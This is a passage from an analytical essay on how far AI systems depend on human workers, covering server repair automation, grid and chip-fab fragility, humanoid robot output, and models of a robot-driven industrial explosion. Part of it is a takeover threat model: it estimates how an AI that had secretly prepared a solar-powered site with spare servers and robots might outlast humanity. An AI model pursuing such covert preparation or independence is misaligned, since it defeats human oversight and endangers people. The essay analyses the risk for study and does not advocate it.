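| Wafers, gases and chemicals | Maintain plants, connect deliveries | Control furnaces and reactions | Years, though chip output would fall once stocks ran out |
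| Mines | Place explosives, repair machinery | Drive trucks and trains at some mines | Years in most cases |
| Transport | Drive most lorries, crew ships, load and unload | Steer ships on the open sea, move containers at some ports | Days for generator fuel, weeks for spare parts |

Google has automated much of the diagnosis in server repair but little of the physical work. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which monitoring software takes a faulty machine offline and tests it for many hours. A neural network then identifies which of more than 100 replaceable parts is at fault and prescribes a repair. For a faulty processor, a technician first takes the part out and puts it back, then replaces it, and finally replaces the motherboard, with a new round of tests after each attempt. The software diagnosed 94 per cent of cases on one type of machine and 83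 per cent on another. It cut the average repair time by only 16 to 18 per cent, partly because the hand-written rules it replaced were already good.

Software can also recover from some failures without any repair. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster in which 60 servers trained a model and three were spares. When a training run failed, software retried it about every 11 minutes. A third of these series of retries succeeded, compared with an eighth of manual recoveries, but there were only 12 series. According to *Leto* (2026), restarting on the same hardware fixed 73 per cent of failures in a study of 256 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) but only 23 per cent in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance. Some of the rest need a technician, who may not be on site. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that repair times at a cluster of about 2,000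 AI chips in 2025 depended mainly on when outside servicing firms could come.

Several companies are trying to automate the handling too. Meta has tested two-armed robots on cabling in Iowa since June 2025, and is testing others in Ohio that reseat parts. The robots are slower than technicians, have trouble with cables on the floor and need people to open doors for them, according to tbreak, a technology site. Another Meta robot is a mechanical finger that presses power buttons, according to TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers*. One worker guessed that robots could take over more than 80 per cent of technicians' work, but the machines are still being tested. Google has tested robots for managing hard drives and moving equipment, Data Center Dynamics reports.

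Microsoft is developing robots that handle network cables and clean optical fibres, aiming to build data centres that maintain themselves (Microsoft Research's *Future AI Infrastructure*). Its researchers reject humanoids and human-like hands for most of this work in favour of modular robots for specific tasks (Datatechvibe's *Microsoft Research Details Early-Stage Modular Robotics For Data Centres*). Data centres suit this approach because one owner controls the whole building and fills it with thousands of identical machines.

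*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a design study for data centres in orbit, gives an idea of how much maintenance a site with no staff would need. On its more cautious assumptions, each megawatt of capacity needs 323 to 349 service operations and about 3 to 4 tonnes of replacement hardware a year. At that rate, a gigawatt site would need roughly 900 operations a day. The figure for a site on the ground could be quite different, since hardware in orbit has to withstand radiation. The study includes robots that can rescue other robots, but still assumes technical staff at gigawatt scale.

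AI's most urgent industrial need is electricity. On 28 April 2025, the grid in Spain and Portugal collapsed within seconds after a voltage surge. Automatic equipment disconnected power stations to protect them, which made the collapse worse, and operators in Spain worked into the early hours of the next day to restore the transmission network. A working grid needs few people from hour to hour, but restarting one takes many more because crews may have to visit substations. Storms and ageing equipment also create a steady need for repairs.

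Chip factories, known as fabs, look more automated than power grids. Vehicles on ceiling rails carry sealed boxes of wafers between machines, and a wafer may go through more than 1,000 steps over about three months. Most of the people there keep the machines working, which includes cleaning chambers, replacing worn parts and finding out why a batch has failed. Fabs also recover slowly from interruptions. When a winter storm cut off power to Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, in February 2021, the fab took more than a month to return to normal production, even with experts on hand and the rest of the world economy running.

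Making the most advanced chips also requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML produces. ASML has more than 5,000 suppliers, according to dnhkng's blog essay *The Silicon Leash*. The unsigned online report *The Machine Behind AI* says that two of them, the German firms Zeiss and Trumpf, make parts that nobody else can supply. It also says that the three manufacturers of the fast memory used with AI chips all depend on the same packaging company and insulating film. A buyer who switched between these manufacturers would still be exposed to a failure at the packaging company or the film's supplier.

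Stoppages earlier in the supply chain spread more slowly because companies hold stocks. In September 2024 Hurricane Helene closed the mines at Spruce Pine in North Carolina, which supply most of the very pure quartz for the crucibles in which wafer makers melt silicon. The mines reopened within weeks, and chip production continued. Mining is partly automated. Rio Tinto runs driverless trucks and trains at iron ore mines in Western Australia from a control centre in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away, but mechanics still have to service the trucks in person.

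### If everyone stopped work today

If everyone in the world stopped work today and never went back, AI systems would have only the robots that exist now. No large power grid has ever run without staff, so it is hard to say exactly how long one would last.

Demand for electricity would fall sharply as factories and offices closed. Automatic controls can handle small changes in demand, but operators plan for large ones and decide which power stations to start or stop. Many grids would probably fail within a day or two, some within hours, and a few that run mainly on hydroelectric power might last longer. Data centres would switch to batteries, which last for minutes, and then to diesel generators, which commonly have fuel for one to three days. Most AI models would therefore stop running within about a week.

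An AI that had taken over every control computer on the grid could do little about this. During a blackout, substations operate their switches with batteries, which typically last from several hours to a few days. Once the batteries ran out, the switches would stop responding to remote commands, and somebody would have to go to the substation in person. Coal-fired power stations might have two months of coal on site, but nobody would be there to clear a conveyor if it became blocked.

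Within weeks the fabs would be in much worse condition than Samsung's was in 2021. Unfinished wafers would be ruined, and dust and moisture would get into rooms where the air was no longer filtered. Water pumps and food deliveries depend on the same electricity and fuel, so a complete stoppage would also kill many of the strikers. That makes it a very bad way to fight an AI that ruled at level 3. Cutting the lines to particular data centres would do people far less harm.

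Over the following years the servers themselves would fail. Lablup notes that Meta's training of Llama 3, on up to 16,384 GPUs, was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. But training is unusually fragile, because thousands of chips work in step and one failure can halt them all. A finished model can run on a single server. With eight GPUs to a server, Meta had about 2,048 servers, so each would have averaged about 264 days between interruptions (54 × 2,048 ÷ 419). A restart would fix some of these.

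IBM has reported hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month in its AI clusters, with many failures requiring repair by the manufacturer, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). If this means that a fraction f of the working servers fails each month, and nobody repairs any, the share still working after n months is:

share still working = (1 − f)ⁿ

Between 54 and 78 per cent of the servers would still work after one year, and between 5 and 30 per cent after five years. AI Impacts puts the lifetime of GPUs at five to seven years, though an AI that could not replace its chips would have good reason to make them last longer by running them gently and keeping them cool.

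Chips would therefore outlast the grid by years, and an AI with its own power supply might survive the blackout. Take one server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. It has 1,536 gigabytes of fast memory, about three times what a model with a trillion parameters needs at 4 bits each. The server draws up to about 14 kilowatts, or 336 kWh a day. At 1.1 kWh a day per square metre of solar panel, it needs:

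336 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 305 square metres of panel

That is slightly more than the area of a tennis court, plus batteries for the night and extra panels for cloudy weeks. At IBM's failure rates, a server would last 20 to 50 months on average. Thirty servers used one after another would last 50 to 125 years if stored hardware did not age, but perhaps several decades in practice. The world's data centres contain far more than 30 servers, and a few robots able to swap parts and connect panels could keep a small AI running on the equipment people had left behind.

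Such an AI would not yet be self-sufficient, but it would have decades to learn how to make chips. It also would not have to copy today's industry, which companies have optimised for cost and speed. For example, an electron beam can draw very fine circuits on a wafer without an ASML machine. This method is far too slow for mass production, but it might be good enough for an AI that has no customers to supply.

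This weakens the claim that an AI would necessarily destroy itself by killing everyone. An AI that had prepared nothing would stop running within about a week, but one that had secretly prepared a site with solar panels, spare servers and capable robots might survive. The risk would still be enormous, because a fire could destroy its few machines, and it would have to learn to refine silicon and build motors before the spare parts ran out.

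### How many people it takes

Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain the present AI population, but no detailed count exists. She hopes for one that would show how many people, machines and power stations millions of AI systems require, and how many people could die without affecting those systems.

The environmental group Globaia has begun mapping the supply chain. Its online atlas divides the chain into 109 stages linked by 213 dependencies, and marks 394 sites. At 32 of the stages, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. These figures don't count workers, and the atlas marks far fewer sites than need attention, since the United States alone has tens of thousands of electrical substations.

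Even with perfect data, somebody would have to decide whom to include. Suppose a power station has 200 staff and sells a tenth of its electricity to data centres. In proportion to the electricity, 20 of its staff work for AI. But if the station supplied only the data centres, it would still need most of the 200, because a turbine running at low power needs nearly as much maintenance as one at full power. The farmers who feed the staff belong in the count at level 3, where the AI relies on human workers who have to eat, but not at level 4. Depending on these choices, the count could reasonably be well above or below Cotra's guess.

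Far fewer people might be enough to sustain a smaller AI population. Most of the world's copper, fuel and shipping serves people, and machines without human customers could do without much of the economy. However, they couldn't shrink every industry in proportion. A factory that makes 1,000 chips a year needs almost the same variety of machines, gases and expertise as one that makes a million.

### Skill or numbers

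Lee doubts that AI could be self-sufficient because the necessary tasks are scattered, some of the knowledge is tacit, and machines wear out. Some of these problems come from a lack of skill, which an AI can solve by learning and then copying what it has learned to every compatible robot. Others require more machines in more places.

Tacit knowledge is workers' unwritten know-how. In his discussion with Cotra, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings prevent a certain fault on a certain machine, and possibly nobody has recorded them. Lee admits he doesn't know the industry well enough to hold a strong view.

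Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI systems to do this work, because it is profitable. When Lee asks whether replacing a fab's staff would make it produce more, Cotra answers that the larger gain would come from building more fabs, which a shortage of trained people now limits. She also argues that AI systems may become very good at learning unfamiliar work. They could read the textbooks, do a job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

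Google's repair software partly supports the first reply. It learned in part from records of technicians' past repairs, so it picked up some of their know-how without anyone writing it down as rules. After training on one generation of Nvidia servers, it needed only a tenth as much data to become good enough for the next. But experts also spent many months labelling faults for each type of machine, and the software had examples from thousands of similar machines. A fab, by contrast, may have only a few machines of a given type, each with its own quirks.

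The problem with the second reply is that mistakes can damage equipment and experiments can take months. Wen and colleagues designed one version of their software to avoid repairs that technicians had seldom tried, because an unsuitable repair could damage the hardware, for instance if somebody swapped a high-voltage part with the power still on. In a fab, each wafer takes three months, so there is time for only four complete experiments a year if they run one after another. An AI could run hundreds of wafers in parallel with different settings and measure them after each step, as engineers do now, but it would still need a working fab to practise in, and it would be much better off learning while the experts were still there.

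Tacit knowledge is mainly a problem of skill, and AI systems have an advantage because they can pool what they learn. In Lablup's cluster, a storage problem appeared only when about 60 servers ran together, and five organisations had to combine their data to find the cause. Copies of one AI could share such data without negotiating between companies. Clara Collier pointed out in the debate that many obscure suppliers further up the chain would be much less profitable to automate. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn this work along with many other tasks, just as language models learned to code, write essays and answer history questions at around the same time. If she is wrong, a neglected step such as making a special film could hold up the whole chain.

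The problem with scattered tasks is more the number of robots needed. An essay by Lee, quoted by a reader on Understanding AI, lists repairing overhead power lines and buried optical fibre, driving delivery trucks and replacing failing servers. Even if every robot could climb a pole and repair a cable, each district would still need one, with spare parts and a way to get around. A program that has learned to repair pumps can't help at a mine without a robot to run it. The reader suggested banning robots that can do such work, so that computers would still need people. This would directly block level 4, but governments would have to enforce the ban against companies like Meta and Microsoft, which are already paying for such robots.

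Wear belongs to both groups. The human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts, whereas Lee worries about robots that break down after a week. If each repair takes R days of another robot's work, and each robot works for L days between breakdowns, the share of the fleet's working time that goes on repairs is:

share spent on repairs = R ÷ L

If each robot broke down every seven days and took one day to repair, the robots would spend a seventh of their time repairing one another, which is tolerable. If each repair took seven days, including making the replacement parts, they would have no time for anything else. Robots that lasted 1,000 days would spend less than 1 per cent of their time on the same seven-day repairs. Better engineering can make robots last longer, but a fleet that wears out quickly also needs more robots and spare parts to do the same work.

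Lee says that how durable the robots must be depends partly on how many an AI needs. If it needed only about a thousand, it could keep repairing or replacing them even if they broke down every week. He also thinks that very cheap and reliable robots could do most jobs even with poor hands, perhaps after someone had fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs.

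## How many robots are built today, and what limits output

Repairing mines, substations and telephone poles requires robots that can travel to them, and few such robots exist. Factories have about 5 million industrial robots, nearly all fixed in one place. Companies have built tens of thousands of humanoids, but few seem to do regular paid work.

### Industrial robots

Statisticians define an industrial robot as a reprogrammable machine that moves a tool or gripper along at least three axes. Most are arms like those in car factories. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, 11 per cent more than in 2024. This brought the number in use to a record 5 million. China installed 354,000, or 59 per cent of the total. The United States came second with almost 38,500, just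 ahead of Japan.

The most common job for robots is moving things, such as lifting parts in and out of other machines or stacking boxes. Many others weld or assemble products, and some paint, glue or cut.

The number in use rose by 9 per cent, or about 420,000, so some 180,000 older robots must have dropped out of the count. The federation doesn't track individual machines and assumes that each one works for 12 years. Even if that figure is only roughly right, industrial arms last far longer than the robots Lee worries about, which break down after a week. But the arms work indoors on a fixed base, and technicians service them.

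### Counts of humanoids

Chinese companies shipped about 14,400 humanoid robots in 2025, or 84.7 per cent of the world total, which implies about 17,000 shipments worldwide. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) compares this with the first half of 2026, when a national industry group counted more than 40,000 shipments from China, or 97 per cent of the total. The two figures come from separate reports, and neither report disclosed how it counted shipments, so they are a poor guide to how fast output grew.

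Market researchers counted about half as many humanoids in the same six months. Global Times (2026) reports that Smart Analytics Global credited the Chinese company AgiBot with about 8,400 shipments and 44 per cent of the market. Counterpoint Research's figures, which AgiBot gave to the newspaper, were 9,700 shipments and 43.1 per cent. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) gives a total close to Counterpoint's.

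| Count | Period | World total |
|---|---|---|
| Report published in March 2026 | 2025 | about 17,000 (from China's share) |
| Smart Analytics Global | First half of 2026 | about 19,000 (from AgiBot's share) |
| Yu | First half of 2026 | over 22,000 |
| Counterpoint Research | First half of 2026 | about 22,500 (from AgiBot's share) |
| Chinese industry group | First half of 2026 | over 41,000 (from China's share) |

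Some counts may be higher because they include robots that nobody has bought yet, but this would not double a total. AgiBot's main rival, Unitree, built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked only 5,215 as sales because some customers had not yet accepted their robots. The largest of these numbers is only 10 per cent above the smallest.

The definition of a humanoid probably matters more. Unitree's popular G1 is about 1.3 metres tall and weighs 35 kilograms, and some companies put a human-like torso on wheels. A count that includes these machines will be much larger than one limited to full-size robots with legs. UBTech, for example, sold only 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025. Market researchers may also miss some of the smaller firms among China's more than 140 humanoid manufacturers. The range of 19,000 to 22,500 still looks more reliable, because separate research firms arrived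 at similar totals, while an industry group has a reason to prefer a large number.

Output has risen since then. AgiBot had built 20,000 humanoids in total by September. Another Chinese company, PrimeBOT, completed its 5,000th personal robot on 25 October and announced its 10,000th two weeks later. In those two weeks it made almost as many robots as Unitree built in all of 2025, though PrimeBOT's are consumer products that start at 19,999 yuan (about $3,000).

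China expects to make more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026. To get there, its companies would need to produce about 60,000 in the second half of the year by the industry group's count, or more than 80,000 by Smart Analytics Global's. 100,000 is only a sixth of the number of industrial robots factories install in a year.

### Tesla's first production robots

Tesla announced in its third-quarter report, published on 21 October 2026, that it had started making its Optimus humanoid on high-volume lines in Fremont, California. It called these its first "production-quality" robots. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) notes that Tesla gave neither a price nor the number built. Production had been due to start in late July or August, according to eWeek's *Tesla Optimus Robot Launch Timeline Targets 2027 Scale* (2026).

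Tesla is keeping its first Optimus robots to collect training data. Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* describes a plan for 10,000 to 20,000 of them to practise many kinds of task. Tesla collects driving data from millions of cars, but it has no such fleet of humanoids, so it has to build one before the robots can learn from experience on that scale.

Tesla designed the Fremont line to make a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, thinks reaching that rate will take "probably at least a year, maybe a little longer", according to Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Reverses After-Hours Gains As Tesla Cuts Full-Year Capex Guidance* (2026). He expects to supply outside customers around the end of 2027. Parts of the design are still changing, as cash.ch's *Musk schwärmt nach Tesla-Gewinneinbruch von Robotern* (2026) reports.

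Musk's earlier forecasts are a reason for caution. In January 2025 he predicted that Tesla would build roughly 10,000 Optimus robots that year. Tesla missed the target, and a year later he admitted that none of its robots was doing useful work in its factories, according to Electrek.

### How many humanoids do useful work

The International Federation of Robotics counted humanoids for the first time in 2025 and found that companies had sold about 7,000 for industrial and professional use. Many buyers wanted them to gather training data, and carmakers testing humanoids typically use fewer than ten, according to DC News' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja în fabricile*. If the world total for 2025 was about 17,000, some 10,000 went elsewhere, presumably to universities, entertainers, shops and private buyers.

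La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica* puts the number of commercial humanoids in operation in mid-2026 at 7,000 to 8,000, without naming a source. Three American companies account for about 480 of them. Agility Robotics has some 250 in warehouses and other logistics work, Figure has about 150 at BMW and other partners, and Apptronik has about 80. Unitree has shipped many more, but a large share of its robots went into research and development. One AgiBot robot demonstrates the tea ceremony at a theme park in Zhuhai. Home use is only beginning, and PrimeBOT delivered its first personal robots on 1 October. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, expects commercial services to adopt robots faster than households or industry.

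In the best-known factory trial, Figure's robots worked for 11 months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and helped make more than 30,000 cars. By Figure's own account, they loaded over 90,000 sheet-metal parts, or 72 an hour, in about 1,250 hours, which is 31 weeks of work for one person at 40 hours a week. Figure also found that the forearm, which packs motors and wiring into a small space, was one of the parts that failed most often. The trial shows that a humanoid can do one repetitive job on a real production line, but it was too short to show whether the robot would last for years.

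Even a little downtime per robot can greatly reduce a production line's output, because one stopped robot can hold up all the others. If ten robots work in sequence and each is available 95 per cent of the time, with independent breakdowns, the line runs only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60 per cent of the time. Factories can reduce the problem by keeping spare robots or storing half-finished products between steps.

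Breakdowns also raise the cost of each hour of work:

purchase cost per hour = price ÷ hours worked before replacement

Unitree's G1 starts at about $16,000, and its larger H1 costs around $90,000. UBTech earned about 820 million yuan from its 1,079 full-size humanoids and related services, or roughly $114,000 per robot. Tesla is aiming for $20,000 to $30,000. A $25,000 robot would cost $20 an hour if it lasted 1,250 working hours, and $1.25 an hour if it lasted 20,000. Electricity adds only a few cents an hour. But if every five robots need a technician who earns $30 an hour, that adds $6 an hour per robot, which is several times the hourly cost of the more durable machine.

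### The parts that are hard to make

*China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* (Li, 2026) argues that mass production has outrun proven demand. PrimeBOT's two weeks in October and November also suggest that a shortage of parts isn't stopping companies from making small, cheap robots. Strong, precise robots are harder to supply. According to a transcript from AllMind, Musk told investors in July that "there is no supply chain" for Optimus, and that Tesla has had to create one or make the parts itself.

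Many of the parts that are hard to make are in the joints, including the gears that let a fast motor turn an elbow slowly. Many robots use a strain-wave gearbox. The motor turns an oval plug inside a thin, flexible cup with teeth on the outside, and the plug presses these teeth into a rigid toothed ring at two opposite points. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, each turn of the plug moves the cup by two teeth, or a hundredth of a turn. The joint then turns 100 times more slowly than the motor, with almost 100 times the torque after friction. The cup bends with every turn of the motor, so it needs very good steel and accurately cut teeth.

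Other joints are moved by a rod that pushes or pulls, more like a muscle. A planetary roller screw converts the motor's rotation into this straight movement. Its threaded rollers sit between a threaded shaft and a nut and spread the load across many points of contact. Manufacturers have to grind the threads very precisely, which is slow and requires specialised machines.

| Part | Examples of makers | How concentrated supply is |
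|---|---|---|
| Precision gearboxes | Harmonic Drive Systems and Nabtesco (Japan), Leaderdrive (China) | A few specialists; Nabtesco claims about 60 per cent of the market for the type used in larger industrial arms |
| Roller screws | Rollvis (Switzerland), Ewellix (part of Germany's Schaeffler), newer Chinese firms | Few established makers |
| Rare-earth magnets for motors | JL Mag and other Chinese firms | China makes about nine in ten |
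| Hands | Often the robot maker; also Shadow Robot (Britain), Inspire Robots (China) | No standard design |
| Battery cells | CATL and BYD (China), LG (South Korea) | China makes roughly three-quarters or more |
| Chips | Nvidia and Tesla design them; TSMC (Taiwan) and Samsung (South Korea) make them | Very few factories can make the most advanced |

When China began to require export licences for some rare-earth magnets in April 2025, Musk said this was affecting Optimus. Firms outside China can make the same magnets, but building enough factories to replace China's would take years. At level 3, this concentration of production would let a government slow the growth of an AI's robot workforce by withholding a few components, unless the AI already controlled that government.

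Batteries constrain the number of robots less. A million robots with 2.3 kWh batteries like Figure 03's would need 2.3 gigawatt-hours of cells. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) gives its Texas plant a capacity of more than 40 gigawatt-hours a year for one type of cell alone, so the robots would use less than 6 per cent of that annual capacity. Battery packs limit how many cars Tesla can make, but a car needs about 30 times as much battery capacity as a humanoid.

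Joints are a much bigger constraint. Tesla's 2022 prototype had 28 actuators (joint drives) in its body, not counting the hands. At full capacity, the Fremont line would build a million robots, which would need 28 million actuators. That is nearly eight times the number in all the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2025, which needed about 3.6 million, assuming six joints each. Many of Tesla's actuators would be smaller and less precise, though. Tesla would also need two million hands, which Teslarati calls the toughest part of the design.

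### Converting a car plant

A humanoid contains far less material than a car but has many more powered joints. The approximate figures below compare a mid-size electric car with a full-size humanoid.

| | Electric car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1,800 kg | 60 kg |
| Battery | 75 kWh | 2.3 kWh |
| Main motors | 1 to 3, plus dozens of small ones for windows, pumps and seats | About 28 in the body, plus those in the hands |
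| Rare-earth magnets | 1 to 2 kg | Estimates range from about 1 to 4 kg |
| Frame | Large stamped panels, welded and painted | Small cast or machined parts with plastic covers |

By weight, one car contains enough material for 30 humanoids, so a shortage of metal would not prevent carmakers from switching to robots. But 30 humanoids need about 840 body actuators, while the car needs only a few drive motors.

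Tesla replaced a car line at its Fremont plant with a robot line in less than six months. The last Model S and Model X cars left the line in early May 2026, and workers took 46 days to remove the old equipment. By 21 October, the first Optimus robots were coming off the new line. Tesla had announced the change in January and had been developing the robot for years, so a company starting from nothing would take longer.

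A converted plant can keep its building, power supply, loading bays and much of its workforce. It has little use for the presses that stamp body panels or the ovens that dry paint. Instead it needs stations for assembling joints and hands, and test rigs that run each joint under load and calibrate its sensors. Engineers can reprogram some of the welding arms to move parts, but will usually have to change their grippers and safety fences.

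Suppliers have to convert to making robot parts as well. In September Tesla approved three Chinese car-parts companies, Tuopu, Joyson and Sanhua, to mass-produce components for its Optimus robot, so car-parts makers can evidently learn to make some robot parts. But if a carmaker converted ten plants to robots at once, the plants would soon compete with each other for gearboxes, roller screws and the machines that grind them.

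A finished production line can still run well below capacity. Tesla used to list a capacity of about 100,000 cars a year for the Model S and Model X. In the year to March 2026, it made about 50,500 vehicles other than its two best-selling models, including Cybertrucks built in Texas. The Model S and X line therefore ran at about half its listed capacity at most, although it had been making the same two cars for a decade.

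## How fast machines could build more machines

People still do much of the work in robot factories, and in the mines and workshops that supply them. If machines did all of it, every new machine could help build the next, and output would grow like compound interest. An industrial explosion is very fast growth of this kind. Its speed matters most at level 3, where an AI would depend on human workers until it had built enough machines to replace them. At level 4, the speed determines how soon a small group of surviving machines could rebuild.

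A shortage of workers limits this kind of growth today. Binder points out that extra factories would be useless because nobody would be free to staff them. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest goes toward replacing worn-out equipment.

### Reinvesting output

The simplest model has one product, a machine that can make more machines:

growth rate = share of output reinvested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

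Capital means the machines and buildings used in production, and depreciation is the fraction that wears out each year. Suppose the machines reinvest 80 per cent of their output, each makes the equivalent of one new machine a year, and 10 per cent wear out:

0.8 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.7 a year

Growth compounds continuously because new machines start work as soon as they are ready. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, divided by the growth rate:

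0.69 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1 year

If the machines reinvested only 20 per cent of their output, growth would fall to 10 per cent a year and doubling would take about seven years. If they reinvested 10 per cent, they would only replace what wore out.

A real economy makes thousands of products that depend on one another. In the 1930s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) explains that each process in his model turns fixed amounts of some goods into fixed amounts of others. The task is to choose how much to run each process so that the output of every good is at least ρ times the amount used as input, with ρ as large as possible. If the largest possible ρ is greater than 1, the economy can expand without outside supplies.

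For example, take an invented economy with two goods, in which each process lasts a year and uses up its inputs.

| To make | Steel used | Machines used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 tonne of steel | 0.1 tonnes | 0.2 |
| 1 machine | 0.8 tonnes | 0.1 |

If the economy starts with 20 tonnes of steel and 10 machines, it can finish the year with 40 tonnes and 20 machines. Making them takes 0.1 × 40 + 0.8 × 20 = 20 tonnes of steel and 0.2 × 40 + 0.1 × 20 = 10 machines, which is all it has. It can double again the next year, so ρ is 2. An economy that started with 10 tonnes and 20 machines could not double both goods in the first year, because that would take 34 tonnes of steel, so it would have to correct its mix first.

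Over a long enough period, this correction is worth making even for somebody who ultimately wants something else, such as ships. According to *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model*, *turnpike theorems*, named after fast toll roads, show that the best long-term plan stays close to the path of fastest growth for most of that time.

### Binder's calculation

Binder applied von Neumann's method to the United States. The government's 2017 input-output tables record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables record the equipment and buildings that industries own. His technical write-up, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses 398 of these industries and adds one for robots and one for computing. He assumes that machines can do all the work but that production methods otherwise stay the same.

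If nothing goes to consumers, each industry's output has three uses:

output = materials used up + replacements for worn-out equipment + new equipment

In symbols, with x standing for the list of outputs from every industry:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

For each dollar of an industry's output, A is the materials it uses, D is the replacements it uses and K is the equipment it needs, while g is the growth rate. If there were a single industry that used 40 cents of materials and 10 cents of replacements per dollar of output, and needed a dollar of equipment, the equation would be 1 = 0.4 + 0.1 + g, so g would be 0.5 a year. With 400 industries, a computer finds the highest growth rate and the mix of industries that achieves it.

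The table converts Binder's growth rates into doubling times in years. Each row adds another cost or delay to the ones above it.

| What the calculation includes | Plants run as they do now | Plants staffed day and night | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Costlier mining and a move away from fossil fuels | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
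| Construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns, since robots could work all night but tools would still wear out and furnaces would still have to cool. He bases his main result, a doubling roughly every year, on this expectation. His figure of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output also falls between the two columns. Data from 18 industrial countries gave similar results.

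Delays slow growth less than one might expect. The table assumes an average wait of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Because builders add materials gradually, an average wait of six months corresponds to about a year of construction. Even with average waits of two years for buildings and six months for equipment, the economy would double in about a year and a half, before allowing for depletion or consumption.

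Robots and data centres make up only about 2 per cent of output in the fastest-growing economy. Construction makes up almost 20 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent in the United States now, and machinery 17 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent. In Binder's own write-up, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years with plants running as they do now. That is still fast, but the slowdown is significant, although his August article says it would not be.

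Binder finds enough iron, aluminium and coal for an economy many times larger. Copper would become harder to mine, though aluminium can replace it in most wiring. Oil is scarcer. According to the appendix to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, there is enough oil to build roughly a second copy of the world's present capital, but not enough for an economy five times the size. If plants were staffed day and night, replacing fossil fuels with solar power and four hours of battery storage would lengthen the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years, not counting construction delays. Binder agreed with a reader's objection that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, so the doubling time would be longer than 1.5 years.

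### The first doubling takes longer

These doubling times apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The United States has too many shops and offices and too few machine-tool factories, so it would first have to spend a few years building the industries that build everything else. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models this transition with 71 broader industries and assumes that living standards don't fall.

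He uses energy output to measure the size of the economy, because every industry needs energy and power stations are slow to build. Energy output first doubles after 4.3 years if plants run as they do now, or after 2.4 years if they run day and night. Realistic construction delays raise the day-and-night figure to about four years. The next doubling takes only about two years. The number of robots grows from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, and to hundreds of millions by the eighth year if plants run day and night.

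Stripping existing buildings for materials would save a few months at most. Most of the economy's surplus is housing and commercial property, which is of little use for making machine tools. An AI indifferent to people's living standards could free up more materials and energy than Binder allows for, but it would still be short of machinery.

The explosion could also start small. In a simpler version of the model, investors put a fixed share of national output into a separate, fully automated sector. Total output doubles in about five years if that share is 13 per cent, and in about twelve if it is 0.1 per cent. An AI that controlled only a small part of the economy would therefore be delayed by several years but could still grow rapidly, provided that it had machines able to do every job and that nobody stopped it. During the delay, people would have time to notice the new mines and factories.

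### Robot factories that improve

Davidson and Hadshar's Forethought note describes fully automated robot factories as the second stage of an industrial explosion, after a first stage in which AI directs human labour. In that second stage, many kinds of machine in many factories would make parts for one another. Together they could reproduce the whole set, though no single robot would copy itself unaided.

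The last doubling in the number of robots worldwide took six years. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that, with present physical technology and plenty of AI to do the thinking, the first doublings might take about a year each. In their appendix, they give a more cautious estimate of "a few years", based on a hypothetical case in which humanoids build new factories from scratch without any help. In reality, people would help and could convert existing factories, so they expect the true figure to be towards the short end of their range. They note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years. But these industries could draw workers, steel and electricity from a much larger economy, while a self-sufficient system would have to expand all its suppliers at the same time.

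The two estimates provide less independent confirmation than they seem to, because both assume that the AI can already do the work, and both are mainly estimates of how long equipment takes to produce more equipment.

Davidson and Hadshar then argue that growth would speed up. In many industries, costs have followed a learning curve, falling by a roughly fixed share each time output doubles. If it takes m doublings to halve the cost, then:

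cost after each doubling = previous cost × 2^(−1/m)

They put m at 3 for the economy as a whole, so each doubling cuts costs by about 21 per cent. They put it at only 0.2 for computer chips, which they regard as an outlier, and guess that it is between 1 and 5 for robots. They assume that if robots take half as much effort to make, their number will also double twice as fast.

Growing from 100,000 robots to a billion is a 10,000-fold increase, which takes about 13 doublings (2¹³ is 8,192). A billion robots working day and night would work as many hours as 4.2 billion people working 40 hours a week. The next table shows how long 13 doublings would take under different assumptions about learning.

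| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost per doubling | Total time if the first doubling takes 1 year | Total time if the first doubling takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs never fall | 0% | 13 years | 39 years |
| 5 | 13% | 6.5 years | 19 years |
| 3 | 21% | 4.6 years | 14 years |
| 1 | 50% | 2 years | 6 years |

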